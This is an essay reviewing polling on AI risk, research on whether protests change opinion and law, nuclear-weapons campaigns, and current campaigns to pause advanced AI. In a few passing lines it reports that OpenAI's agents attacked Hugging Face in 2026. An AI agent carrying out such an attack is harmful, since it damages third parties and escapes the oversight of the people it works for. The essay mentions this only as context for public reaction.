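Americans' general worry about AI rose suddenly in 2023 and then levelled off. Pew, a nonpartisan research centre, has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The "more concerned" share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since (Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026)). Pew last surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

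More people now think AI is developing too fast. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% said so, while 30% thought the pace was fine and 19% were unsure. Pew offered similar choices in February 2026, and 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, while 19% were content with the pace and 16% were unsure (Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026)). The surveys used different samples and wording, but the 14-point gap is probably too large for those differences to explain fully.

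The effect of the Hugging Face attack is harder to see in the polls. Quinnipiac found in September that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. AP-NORC's 64% for "too fast" is almost the same as Pew's figure from February. This fits an accident that frightened people who follow AI closely but did not harm the public. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports a poll of 18–21 September, gives more reason to think opinion was moving.

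In that poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The parties had hardly differed on speed in late May, when 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). AP-NORC's figures in September were 76% and 54%. Trump came out against slowing down between the two polls, so Republicans may have been following him, but the polls can't establish that because they came from different pollsters and used different wording. A majority of Republicans still think AI is moving too fast, which helps supporters of a slowdown, though the trend should probably worry them.

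### Britain, China and other countries

British opinion looks similar to American opinion when pollsters ask about a ban. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed about 2,300 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI. It found that 60% supported outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI and 87% supported making developers prove that a model was safe before releasing it. The safety requirement is easier to support because it sounds like the rules for medicines. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of British and American research, finds mixed evidence on whether people feel positive or negative about AI overall, but suggests that expectations in both countries may lean towards concern.

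People in much of the world view AI more favorably than Americans do. Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. When Americans can give a mixed answer about AI's present effect on society, most do, but 35% call it negative and 10% positive, according to Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*.

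China was the most enthusiastic country in a 2024 Ipsos survey, with 83% of respondents saying that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos polls online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. People who like AI products may also want limits on superintelligence, which the question didn't mention. Pollsters have rarely asked people in China about a halt, and respondents may be reluctant to contradict government policy. The available polling therefore gives American negotiators little help in judging whether Beijing would face pressure at home to accept or refuse an agreement.

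### Few voters put AI first

Jain's poll asked 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 to name their two most important issues. Only 6% named AI. Although 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, a quarter of all voters held that view without naming AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both. The other roughly 4% who named AI must have had other reasons, such as jobs or data centres.

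This could be because people doubt that their vote would affect the danger, or because they give an answer about extinction that they don't really believe. Elsey and Moss, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, saw a similar pattern in 2023, when Americans favoured regulation and even a pause on some AI development, although most did not actively worry about AI. Opinions held this lightly can change quickly in either direction.

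Voters who did care about AI had no obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Two-thirds disapproved of how Trump was handling the issue. Just before the midterms, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) also showed that AI had become unpopular.

The Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. AI was a newly prominent issue in the campaign, but according to an analysis by the newsletter Transformer, it did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Most of those concerned data centres, which residents could oppose because of their electricity bills or water supply without having any view on superintelligence. The election is therefore weak evidence of whether voters want a halt.

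### Testing messages about AI risk

Campaigners want to know whether talking about extinction persuades people or makes them overlook more immediate problems. University of Zurich political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Across three experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 participants to read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms, or about its benefits.

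The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the common objection that campaigns about extinction distract people from present harms. But participants were already much more worried about present harms, and the headlines did not reverse that order. A campaign about extinction alone would therefore rely on the argument that most people find less pressing.

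The experiment measured reactions soon after people had read the headlines, so it can't show whether the extra concern lasted. Research on other subjects suggests it could. In 2018 Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby reported that reading one newspaper opinion piece moved people's views on a policy by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the change lasted at least a month. But an opinion piece gives more reasons than a headline, and the readers had not heard a reply from the other side. In a fight over a real ban, voters would hear both sides, and AI companies would pay for some of the arguments against it.

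## What protest movements have changed in other fields

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, but few put it among their main concerns. Protest is one way to change that. Ideally, a demonstration gets into the news, the coverage makes more people care, some of them vote differently, and politicians change the law. Researchers have tested each of these steps on other causes, and the evidence is weaker for the later steps.

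### Attention

Just Stop Oil was a British group that blocked roads and interrupted sports events to stop the government licensing new oil and gas projects. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, counted its mentions in British newspapers over three years. In April 2023 Extinction Rebellion, a climate group that had moved away from disruption, held a march in London at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest, but Just Stop Oil still got more coverage that month.

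But the group had little control over what journalists wrote. Only about 14% of the articles mentioned licences, and in a small survey in July 2023, just 17 of 250 people could describe its demand accurately. Even so, the number of articles about oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after coverage of the group rose. The main parties were also arguing about licences that summer, so the protests probably account for only part of the increase.

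Attention also fades quickly. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) identified 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022 and tracked what people posted and searched for online. Interest in the protesters' issues jumped, then returned to normal within two weeks. Even the civil rights movement held the public's attention only briefly. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, then fell almost as fast. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act the following summer.

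### Opinion and votes

Protests tend to be largest where people already agree with them, so comparing places with large and small protests proves little about their effects. Researchers can get around this problem by comparing places where it rained on the day of a protest with places where it stayed dry, because rain keeps people at home for reasons unrelated to politics.

On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a new conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held more than 500 rallies across the United States. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, compared counties where it rained that day with similar counties that stayed dry, allowing for how likely rain was in each. In the 2010 House elections, Republican votes were higher in the dry counties by 1.04% of the population. The estimates imply that rain had reduced attendance by about 0.0826%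 of the population, so

votes per extra protester = 1.04 / 0.0826 ≈ 12.6

Democratic votes barely changed, which suggests that the rallies mainly got more Republican supporters to vote. Eighteen months later, strong support for the Tea Party was about six percentage points higher in dry districts. Members of Congress from districts with large protests also voted more conservatively.

An effect of 12.6 votes per attendee is surprisingly large. If it applied to all of the roughly 440,000 people in the lowest attendance estimate, the rallies produced 5.5 million votes, about an eighth of the Republican total. The method assumes that rain affected votes only by reducing attendance, but a wet rally may also be less inspiring, and local newspapers published fewer articles about the Tea Party where it rained. Madestam and colleagues think the rallies mattered because people met there and formed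 local groups that kept organising, in which case the 12.6 votes would include the results of eighteen months' work after the rally. Rain on other dates did not have a comparable effect, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of local weather.

*Do protests work?*, a critical review whose writer had donated to the protest group PauseAI US, examines five studies that used the weather in this way:

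| Protest | Outcome | Estimated effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican votes in 2010 | Increase | Rain may affect more than attendance |
| Riots after Martin Luther King's murder, 1968 | Democratic votes in 1968 | Decrease | Covers an unusually tense period |
| Earth Day, 1970 | Support for environmental spending, birth defects years later | More support, fewer defects | Little clear change in measured pollution |
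| Women's March, 2017 | Votes for women in 2018 | Increase | Rain did not predict attendance, so researchers used other weather |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic votes in 2020 | Increase | Rain before the protests also appeared to change votes |

The review puts a 90% probability on protests working in certain contexts. It estimates that when another 1% of the population protests, the favoured side's vote share rises by about 12 points. But that combined estimate uses only the Tea Party and the Women's March, so it is weak evidence of whether the next movement will succeed.

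Gethin and Pons studied a much wider range of protests and found much smaller effects. They used surveys, including one with about 500,000 respondents, to compare opinion before and after each wave of protests, and between counties with more and fewer protests. Only the Black Lives Matter protests after the police killing of George Floyd clearly coincided with a change in political attitudes, and even that result depended partly on the method. The 2017 Women's March drew more than four million people but didn't consistently change attitudes. In a revised version of the paper, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (2024), they add that the Floyd protests increased legislative activity on racial issues, and that protests generally don't cause a backlash unless they become violent.

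These results conflict less than they seem to. Madestam and colleagues measured what happened after a rally had helped people build local organisations, while Gethin and Pons mostly measured whether a wave of protest changed the opinions of people who had not joined it. A march that changes few minds could still recruit the volunteers who win an election later. But organisers would need to keep those volunteers active, and many recent movements have had no stable leadership.

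Violence can reverse the effect of protest. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests and presidential elections from 1964 to 1972. In mostly white counties, the Democratic vote share rose by about 1.6 points near peaceful protests and fell by 2.2 to 5.4 points near violent ones. Wasow also had a natural experiment for violent protests, though not for peaceful ones. He used rainfall in the week after Martin Luther King's murder to estimate that the riots reduced the Democratic share by 5.6 to 7.9 points in nearby counties. Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in three-quarters of his simulations without those riots. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political scientist Ryan Enos cautions that the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones and came near the height of the century's racial tension.

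### Disruption and moderate allies

In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff describe six experiments on reactions to disruptive protest, covering causes that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. Participants gave less support to movements that blocked roads or vandalised property. They considered these tactics immoral and identified less with the people using them. In five of the experiments, they also became less supportive of the cause. The dilemma is that such tactics can still attract attention and put pressure on institutions.

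Most later studies find that disruptive groups make themselves unpopular, but the results differ on whether they harm their cause. In two experiments with 689 people in Australia and Britain, the psychologist Nylund and colleagues found that extreme climate protests could alienate people from the protesters, but found no sign that the protests reduced support for climate action (Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025)).

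A disruptive group may help its moderate allies, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, showed 2,772 people descriptions of two groups from the same movement. The moderate group's description stayed the same, while the other group used either peaceful or extreme tactics. In the climate experiment, average support for the moderates was 73 out of 100 when the other group was extreme and 69 when it was peaceful. Extreme tactics, such as dousing meat lorries in blood, made ordinary demonstrators look reasonable by comparison. Extreme demands alone did not increase support for the moderates.

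In the animal rights experiment, extreme tactics reduced support for the radical group using them by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderates by only 0.24. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast easier to notice than in ordinary news coverage.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. It had YouGov survey people shortly before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking London's orbital motorway in November 2022, and 1,415 people answered both times. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Markus Ostarek and colleagues later published the analysis in *Nature Sustainability*.

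The study had no comparison group that had missed the news, and a UN climate summit at the same time might explain the general rise in support for climate policies. Support rose no more among people who had become more aware of the protesters. If anything, greater awareness went with slightly less support, though that result could be chance. A campaign could therefore bring moderate groups more supporters without making the law it wants more likely to pass.

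According to Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen found that radical groups usually raise or lower support for moderates, and are more likely to lower it when there is violence. *They’re going too far* reports an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults in which moderate climate activists gained support by openly distancing themselves from radicals.

Disruption also has legal consequences. In 2024, a British court sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to between four and five years in prison, and politicians cited the group's tactics in arguing for tougher protest laws. In Berglund and colleagues' 2023 survey, only 29% of people favoured prison for non-violent disruption such as blocking a road. In the United States, state legislators have introduced 384 anti-protest bills since 2017 and enacted 57, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's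 *The ‘Megaphone Paradox’*.

### The 3.5% figure

Activists often say that a movement wins once 3.5% of the population joins it. The figure comes from research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. In the United States today, that would be about 12 million people.

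Chenoweth has since identified two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, and warned against treating the figure as a law. Few campaigns reached it, and many succeeded with less. Large crowds may also be partly a result of success, because people are more willing to join when a government already looks weak.

Even a reliable threshold for toppling governments would not apply to technology policy. A dictator falls when soldiers, police and officials stop obeying orders, and a very large crowd is likely to include their friends and relatives. A campaign to halt AI needs legislators to pass a law, officials to enforce it and, for a treaty, a foreign government to agree. Twelve million protesters in Washington could frighten Congress but would put no direct pressure on the Chinese government. It is also easier to tell whether a government has fallen than whether a regulation has succeeded,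 because companies and later governments can weaken the regulation for years.

Protest doesn't seem to be getting more effective, even against governments. Gethin and Pons cite a 2023 estimate by Chenoweth that the success rate of non-violent campaigns had fallen to its lowest level in more than a century, although protests had become larger and more frequent.

### From opinion to law

Winning over the public helps only if politicians respond to public opinion. The sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed 30 studies in 2003 and found that opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of their tests, with larger effects on issues people cared about. He has also argued that movements influence policy only through public opinion. But in 2006 he warned that such estimates were too high because researchers tend to study prominent issues, where politicians have the most reason to listen.

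In a 2014 study, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared American opinion on 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002 with what the government did. Once they accounted for the views of affluent people and organised interest groups, the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy.

Critics replied that average and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the middle class and the rich disagreed on only 185 of the proposals. The rich got their way on 53% of those and the middle class on 47%. These results don't show that either group caused the outcome, since politicians may have had their own reasons for agreeing with that group.

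In the same data, even when about 80% of Americans wanted a change, they got it only 43% of the time. This result is less disputed and may matter more to campaigners. Opponents can block a bill at many points in American government, so a movement that wants new restrictions needs more support than one defending the existing law. The 86% who want independent safety standards for AI companies may therefore wait a long time for them.

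Giugni's *Useless Protest?* found that American environmental, anti-nuclear and peace movements had little or no effect on policy between 1975 and 1995, and that any effect depended on combining protest with favourable public opinion and political allies. Brookings' *Protest changes policy when communities stay organized* (2026) similarly argues that mobilisation works when organisers sustain it while also lobbying legislators. Lindqvist, Oser and colleagues report that politically active people, including protesters, are better represented than inactive ones. That could be because protest works, or because parties already pay more attention to the kind of people who protest.

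### The movements researchers leave out

Most of what people know about protest comes from famous movements, and movements often become famous by winning. Gethin and Pons note that Black Lives Matter accounted for about 23% of American protests between 2017 and 2022 but was the subject of much of the recent research. Historians similarly have more to write about a campaign that ended in a treaty than about one that soon fell apart.

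Publication bias makes this worse, because journals are more likely to accept studies that find an effect. If researchers tested a useless tactic 1,000 times, about 50 tests would look statistically significant by chance. A reader of *Protest movements* made this objection to its method of counting studies that supported protest. In that review, Ozden and Glover conclude that most movements achieve little and that protests can change the views of perhaps 2 to 5% of the population. They think a few movements achieve enough to justify funding many.

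More recent reviews have the same problem. Grist reports that one by Yale researchers covered 50 studies and found that climate protests tended to improve media coverage and public opinion without appearing to backfire. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites a German study in which each additional school-strike protest raised the Green vote share by roughly 0.5%. The fund pays for protests, so it has a reason to highlight good results. The effect also cannot keep adding up indefinitely, because a party's vote share cannot exceed 100%.

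### The campaign against nuclear testing

The nuclear campaigns were much closer to the campaign for an AI halt, because they tried to restrain a technology that rival governments believed they needed. The campaign against testing grew out of an accident on 1 March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the boat's crew died that September. Women in a Tokyo suburb started a petition against hydrogen bombs, and more than 30 million Japanese people signed it within a year and a half.

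Scientists gave the movement against nuclear testing evidence that parents could understand. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling presented the UN with a petition from more than 9,000 scientists. Later that year, researchers in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout that the body stores as it does calcium. New organisations, including the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in the United States and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain, turned public fear into political pressure. By 1957 nearly two-thirds of Americans already wanted to stop testing hydrogen bombs if other countries did the same.

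President Eisenhower's officials worried about world opinion when they considered pausing nuclear tests in 1958. But the protest movement could not keep the pause going once the Soviet Union decided to test again in 1961, and President Kennedy resumed American tests despite more protests. That November, an estimated 50,000 women demonstrated in about 60 American cities.

Campaigners had a more direct role in 1963. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. After negotiators agreed on the treaty, Kennedy feared that the Senate would reject it, and Cousins helped organise a public campaign for approval. By September about 80% of Americans supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 80 to 19.

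It is hard to say how much the movement against nuclear testing contributed to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, their countries had each just completed a large series of tests, and both leaders wanted to make it harder for China to develop a bomb. The treaty banned the tests that produced most of the fallout, as one would expect if public fear had driven it, but those tests were also the easiest to monitor. I think the campaign probably made the treaty easier to ratify and made further atmospheric tests politically harder, but it needed two leaders who already wanted an agreement.

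Partial success then weakened the movement. Once testing moved underground, it no longer put strontium in children's teeth, and many supporters turned to other causes. An AI law that dealt only with the most visible harms could weaken a campaign against superintelligence in the same way.

### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was simple enough for voters to judge without understanding warhead counts. In November, 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts approved it in local referendums. Many of those towns also voted for Ronald Reagan, who had promised a military build-up.

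Support for the freeze then spread quickly. In March 1982, more than 150 Vermont town meetings endorsed it. On 12 June, up to a million people gathered in New York, one of the largest demonstrations in American history. That autumn, voters in nine of the ten states that held referendums supported a freeze, with only Arizona against. National polls regularly found about 70% in favour, although support fell sharply when pollsters suggested that the Soviet Union could cheat undetected.

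Congress gave the nuclear freeze movement a much weaker version of what it wanted. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes. After the midterm elections brought in more Democrats, the House passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983, but an amendment would have ended the freeze if arms reductions did not follow. The resolution was not binding, so members could support a popular cause without giving up new weapons. Three weeks later the House voted to fund the MX missile. The Senate rejected its own version of the resolution that October.

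Reagan never accepted the freeze, but his language changed. In April 1982 he said a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and in January 1984 he called for better relations with Moscow. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit. Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser in 1983, later said the White House had taken the freeze seriously because it threatened congressional support for new weapons and might affect the 1984 election.

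Other explanations fit the timing at least as well. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and a NATO exercise in November 1983 seems to have made him aware that Soviet leaders really feared an attack. The largest change came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985 and wanted to spend less on weapons. Supporters of the build-up argue that the American missiles European protesters had tried to stop gave the Soviets a reason to negotiate. The 1987 treaty removed those missiles along with their Soviet counterparts, so both the protesters and the supporters of the build-up could claim success.

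Public fear also led to policies that protesters had not sought. In March 1983 Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, which offered frightened voters protection without a freeze. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate in 1984, endorsed the freeze, but Reagan won 49 states. Voters had many other concerns, the economy was strong, and Reagan was by then talking about peace too. The freeze had won large majorities in polls and referendums, but it did not decide the presidential election.

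### The 2017 ban treaty

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) began in 2007 and relied much less on large demonstrations. It united hundreds of organisations and borrowed its strategy from the successful campaign against landmines. Campaigners talked about what a nuclear explosion would do to hospitals, food supplies and survivors, rather than the balance of power. This focus gave countries without nuclear weapons a reason to claim a say in nuclear policy.

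Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014. Campaigners and friendly governments then took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where nuclear powers have no veto. In December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to begin negotiating a treaty banning the weapons. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the treaty. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part in the negotiations, voted against. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) won the Nobel Peace Prize that year.

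The campaign achieved its immediate aim with a fairly small organisation because sympathetic governments could write the treaty themselves. The nuclear powers have stayed out, though some investors have stopped buying shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, did so in 2018. These results are modest compared with abolition. ICAN's supporters would answer that the treaty is young and that norms take decades to change behaviour. That may be true, but it makes failure hard to recognise.

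### Accidents, leaders and elections

Accidents, leaders' interests and changes of government can each explain part of the success that protesters claim. The *Lucky Dragon* accident helped to create the test-ban movement, and Gorbachev's rise did more for disarmament than any rally. Norway was an early sponsor of the talks on banning nuclear weapons, but became less supportive after a conservative-led government took office in October 2013 and stayed away from the negotiations in 2017. Just Stop Oil said it had won when it ended its campaign in March 2025, but by then a Labour government opposed to new oil and gas licences had replaced a Conservative one. Berglund and colleagues think it is impossible to know whether either party would have acted differently without the protests.

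Campaigns against nuclear power allow a better comparison, because several countries had similar reactors and protests but different results. In 1978, before any major accident, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a finished reactor. The chancellor had hinted that he would resign if he lost, so some of his opponents may have voted against him rather than against nuclear power. In France, President François Mitterrand cancelled one fiercely contested plant after winning office in 1981 but kept most of the nuclear programme. American utilities were cancelling reactors even before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because costs had risen and demand for electricity was growing more slowly.

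Protest and a foreign accident both contributed to Germany's exit from nuclear power. Protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975, and the wider anti-nuclear movement helped create the Green Party. The Greens entered the national government in 1998, and a law to phase out nuclear power followed in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed its decision within months, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011. The last German reactors closed in April 2023. France had no comparable phase-out law to return to after Fukushima, and its government kept nearly all of its reactors running.

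## The campaigns to stop advanced AI and their results so far

Campaigners against advanced AI have gathered well over 100,000 signatures, found dozens of British legislators willing to ask for a ban, and drawn about a thousand people to a single rally, but no government has paused or banned frontier AI. They have been campaigning for less than four years. Germany's anti-nuclear movement had 36 years to grow between the occupation of Wyhl and the Fukushima disaster, and many AI campaigners doubt they will have that long.

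### Letters and appeals

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. During those six months Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2, and Musk, who had signed, announced xAI. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter, so it probably didn't change his plans. The Statement on Superintelligence passed 100,000 signatures within months of its launch in October 2025, but AI development has sped up since.

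A narrower letter may have achieved more. In August 2025 more than 60 politicians signed a letter from the British branch of PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro, according to *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) by the branch's director, Joseph Miller. The politicians had named one company and one failure that was easy to fix. But TIME broke the story at the same time, and the institute may have pressed for access itself.

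Human rights groups have joined the campaigns with a broader demand. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records an appeal to halt all frontier AI, not just superintelligence. No government has agreed to such a moratorium.

Employees of AI companies made a more cautious appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to help build the means of slowing down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The letter may have made slowing down a more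 respectable idea within the industry, but it can't have had much influence on Amodei's September essay, because Amodei had signed the letter himself.

### Marches, hunger strikes and arrests

Until mid-2025, PauseAI's largest London protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI marched past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns on AI's existing harms. About 300 people were there at the peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Many had come because of data centres, water use or the copying of artists' work. PauseAI (2026) told the press that the marchers were demanding that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause, though some marchers may not have known about this demand.

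Around 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally on 21 November, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug organised a march through London on 5 December that also opposed the expansion of data centres, and hundreds more people joined it.

Joseph Miller has suggested that PauseAI's protests double in size every seven months, though he warns against taking the number seriously. Starting from 300 in February, that rate predicts about 700 by late November, so the protests have grown faster than that if the count of 1,000 is right. At the same rate, growing from 1,000 to the million marchers in one of PauseAI UK's hopeful scenarios would take another ten doublings, or nearly six years, but the scenario relies on an AI catastrophe to speed up growth. Miller also says that attendance closely follows organising effort, so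 part of the growth may come from better organisation rather than rising alarm.

American protests support that reading. On 21 March, dozens of people marched between AI companies' San Francisco offices (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*), in what one organiser, Michaël Trazzi, called the biggest AI safety protest in American history. A rally in the same city on 17 September drew about two dozen people (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*), although it came two months after the Hugging Face attack and five days after Amodei's first essay. Holding it on a Thursday morning may have reduced turnout, but alarming news evidently doesn't draw large crowds by itself.

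A nationwide walkout on 20 October had broader backing. The organisers' page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists 18 partners, including the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United. These groups could bring in far more people than PauseAI, though for a vaguer goal. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) describes a call for a freeze on rapid development and for "more thoughtful regulations".

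A few activists have gone much further by holding hunger strikes. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began one outside Anthropic's headquarters that lasted 30 days, according to Futurism. Trazzi held a shorter one outside Google DeepMind in London, asking Hassabis to say that the company would stop if the others did. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries also paused. PauseAI advertised its next march with the words "one down, two to go", meaning that Amodei and Altman should now say the same. Hassabis's statement was a real concession to a specific demand, but it required no change at Google DeepMind, since he could be confident that the others would not all stop.

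Stop AI, an American group that practises civil disobedience, has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. While some of its members were awaiting trial, an investigator for their public defender walked on stage during a talk by Altman to serve a subpoena, which got the case national coverage. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn faced 14 days in jail after a conviction over a protest. Al Bawaba reported this as the first such case in *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). Her sentence is much shorter than the four to five years that a British court gave Just Stop Oil's organisers.

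### Violence

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after hearing that a former member of Stop AI might attack its staff. Stop AI said it had expelled the man for assaulting another member and had warned the police and the company. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. PauseAI condemned the attack and said the suspect had joined its public chat server but had no role in the group.

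No pollster is known to have measured opinion just before and after either event. The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast was almost the same in September as in February, so the petrol bomb had no obvious effect on worries about the technology. Research on other movements suggests, however, that violence would reduce sympathy for the campaigners.

### Lobbying in Westminster

ControlAI campaigns mainly by briefing British legislators individually. By December 2025, more than 100 MPs and peers had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. On 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a Lords debate on an international moratorium and thanked the group for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

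Most of the early speakers agreed about the danger but not about what to do. Lord Strasburger called a moratorium and binding international rules "our only hope". Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term with Trump in the White House. Lord Tarassenko, who had consulted colleagues at the AI Security Institute, thought nobody could enforce one. The minister did not commit to a moratorium and said the government would regulate most AI at the point of use, through existing regulators (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

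PauseAI does similar work on a smaller scale. It proposed a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025. The MP who opened the debate thanked two PauseAI members for their help (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Miller believes three MPs used PauseAI's notes in their speeches. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled an amendment PauseAI had drafted. Two MPs and one peer attended a film screening that the group hosted in Parliament.

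The letter of 11 September, which asked Burnham to back Sobel's bill, was a bigger achievement. Its signatories ranged from John McDonnell, on the left of the Labour Party, to the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, according to *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026). About one in twenty MPs and peers signed it.

Goldsmith also submitted a written question that day about international rules for superintelligence. The answer came on 28 September (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) and repeated the January statement on regulation almost word for word, despite eight months of lobbying and the Hugging Face attack. Regulating AI at the point of use also does little about a company that trains a dangerous model and keeps it in-house.

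Other statements that autumn were less settled. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told a committee chair on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). A week later he complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster (Politics Home, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

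Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had used PauseAI's notes the year before, returned to the issue in the Commons on 26 October. He planned to ask for restrictions on developing superintelligence and for an international agreement, according to *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026). The government has still not adopted a ban.

### The American midterms

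Both sides of the argument over AI regulation spent heavily on the 2026 elections, but neither campaigned for a halt. Leading the Future opposes strict state AI laws and said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulation.

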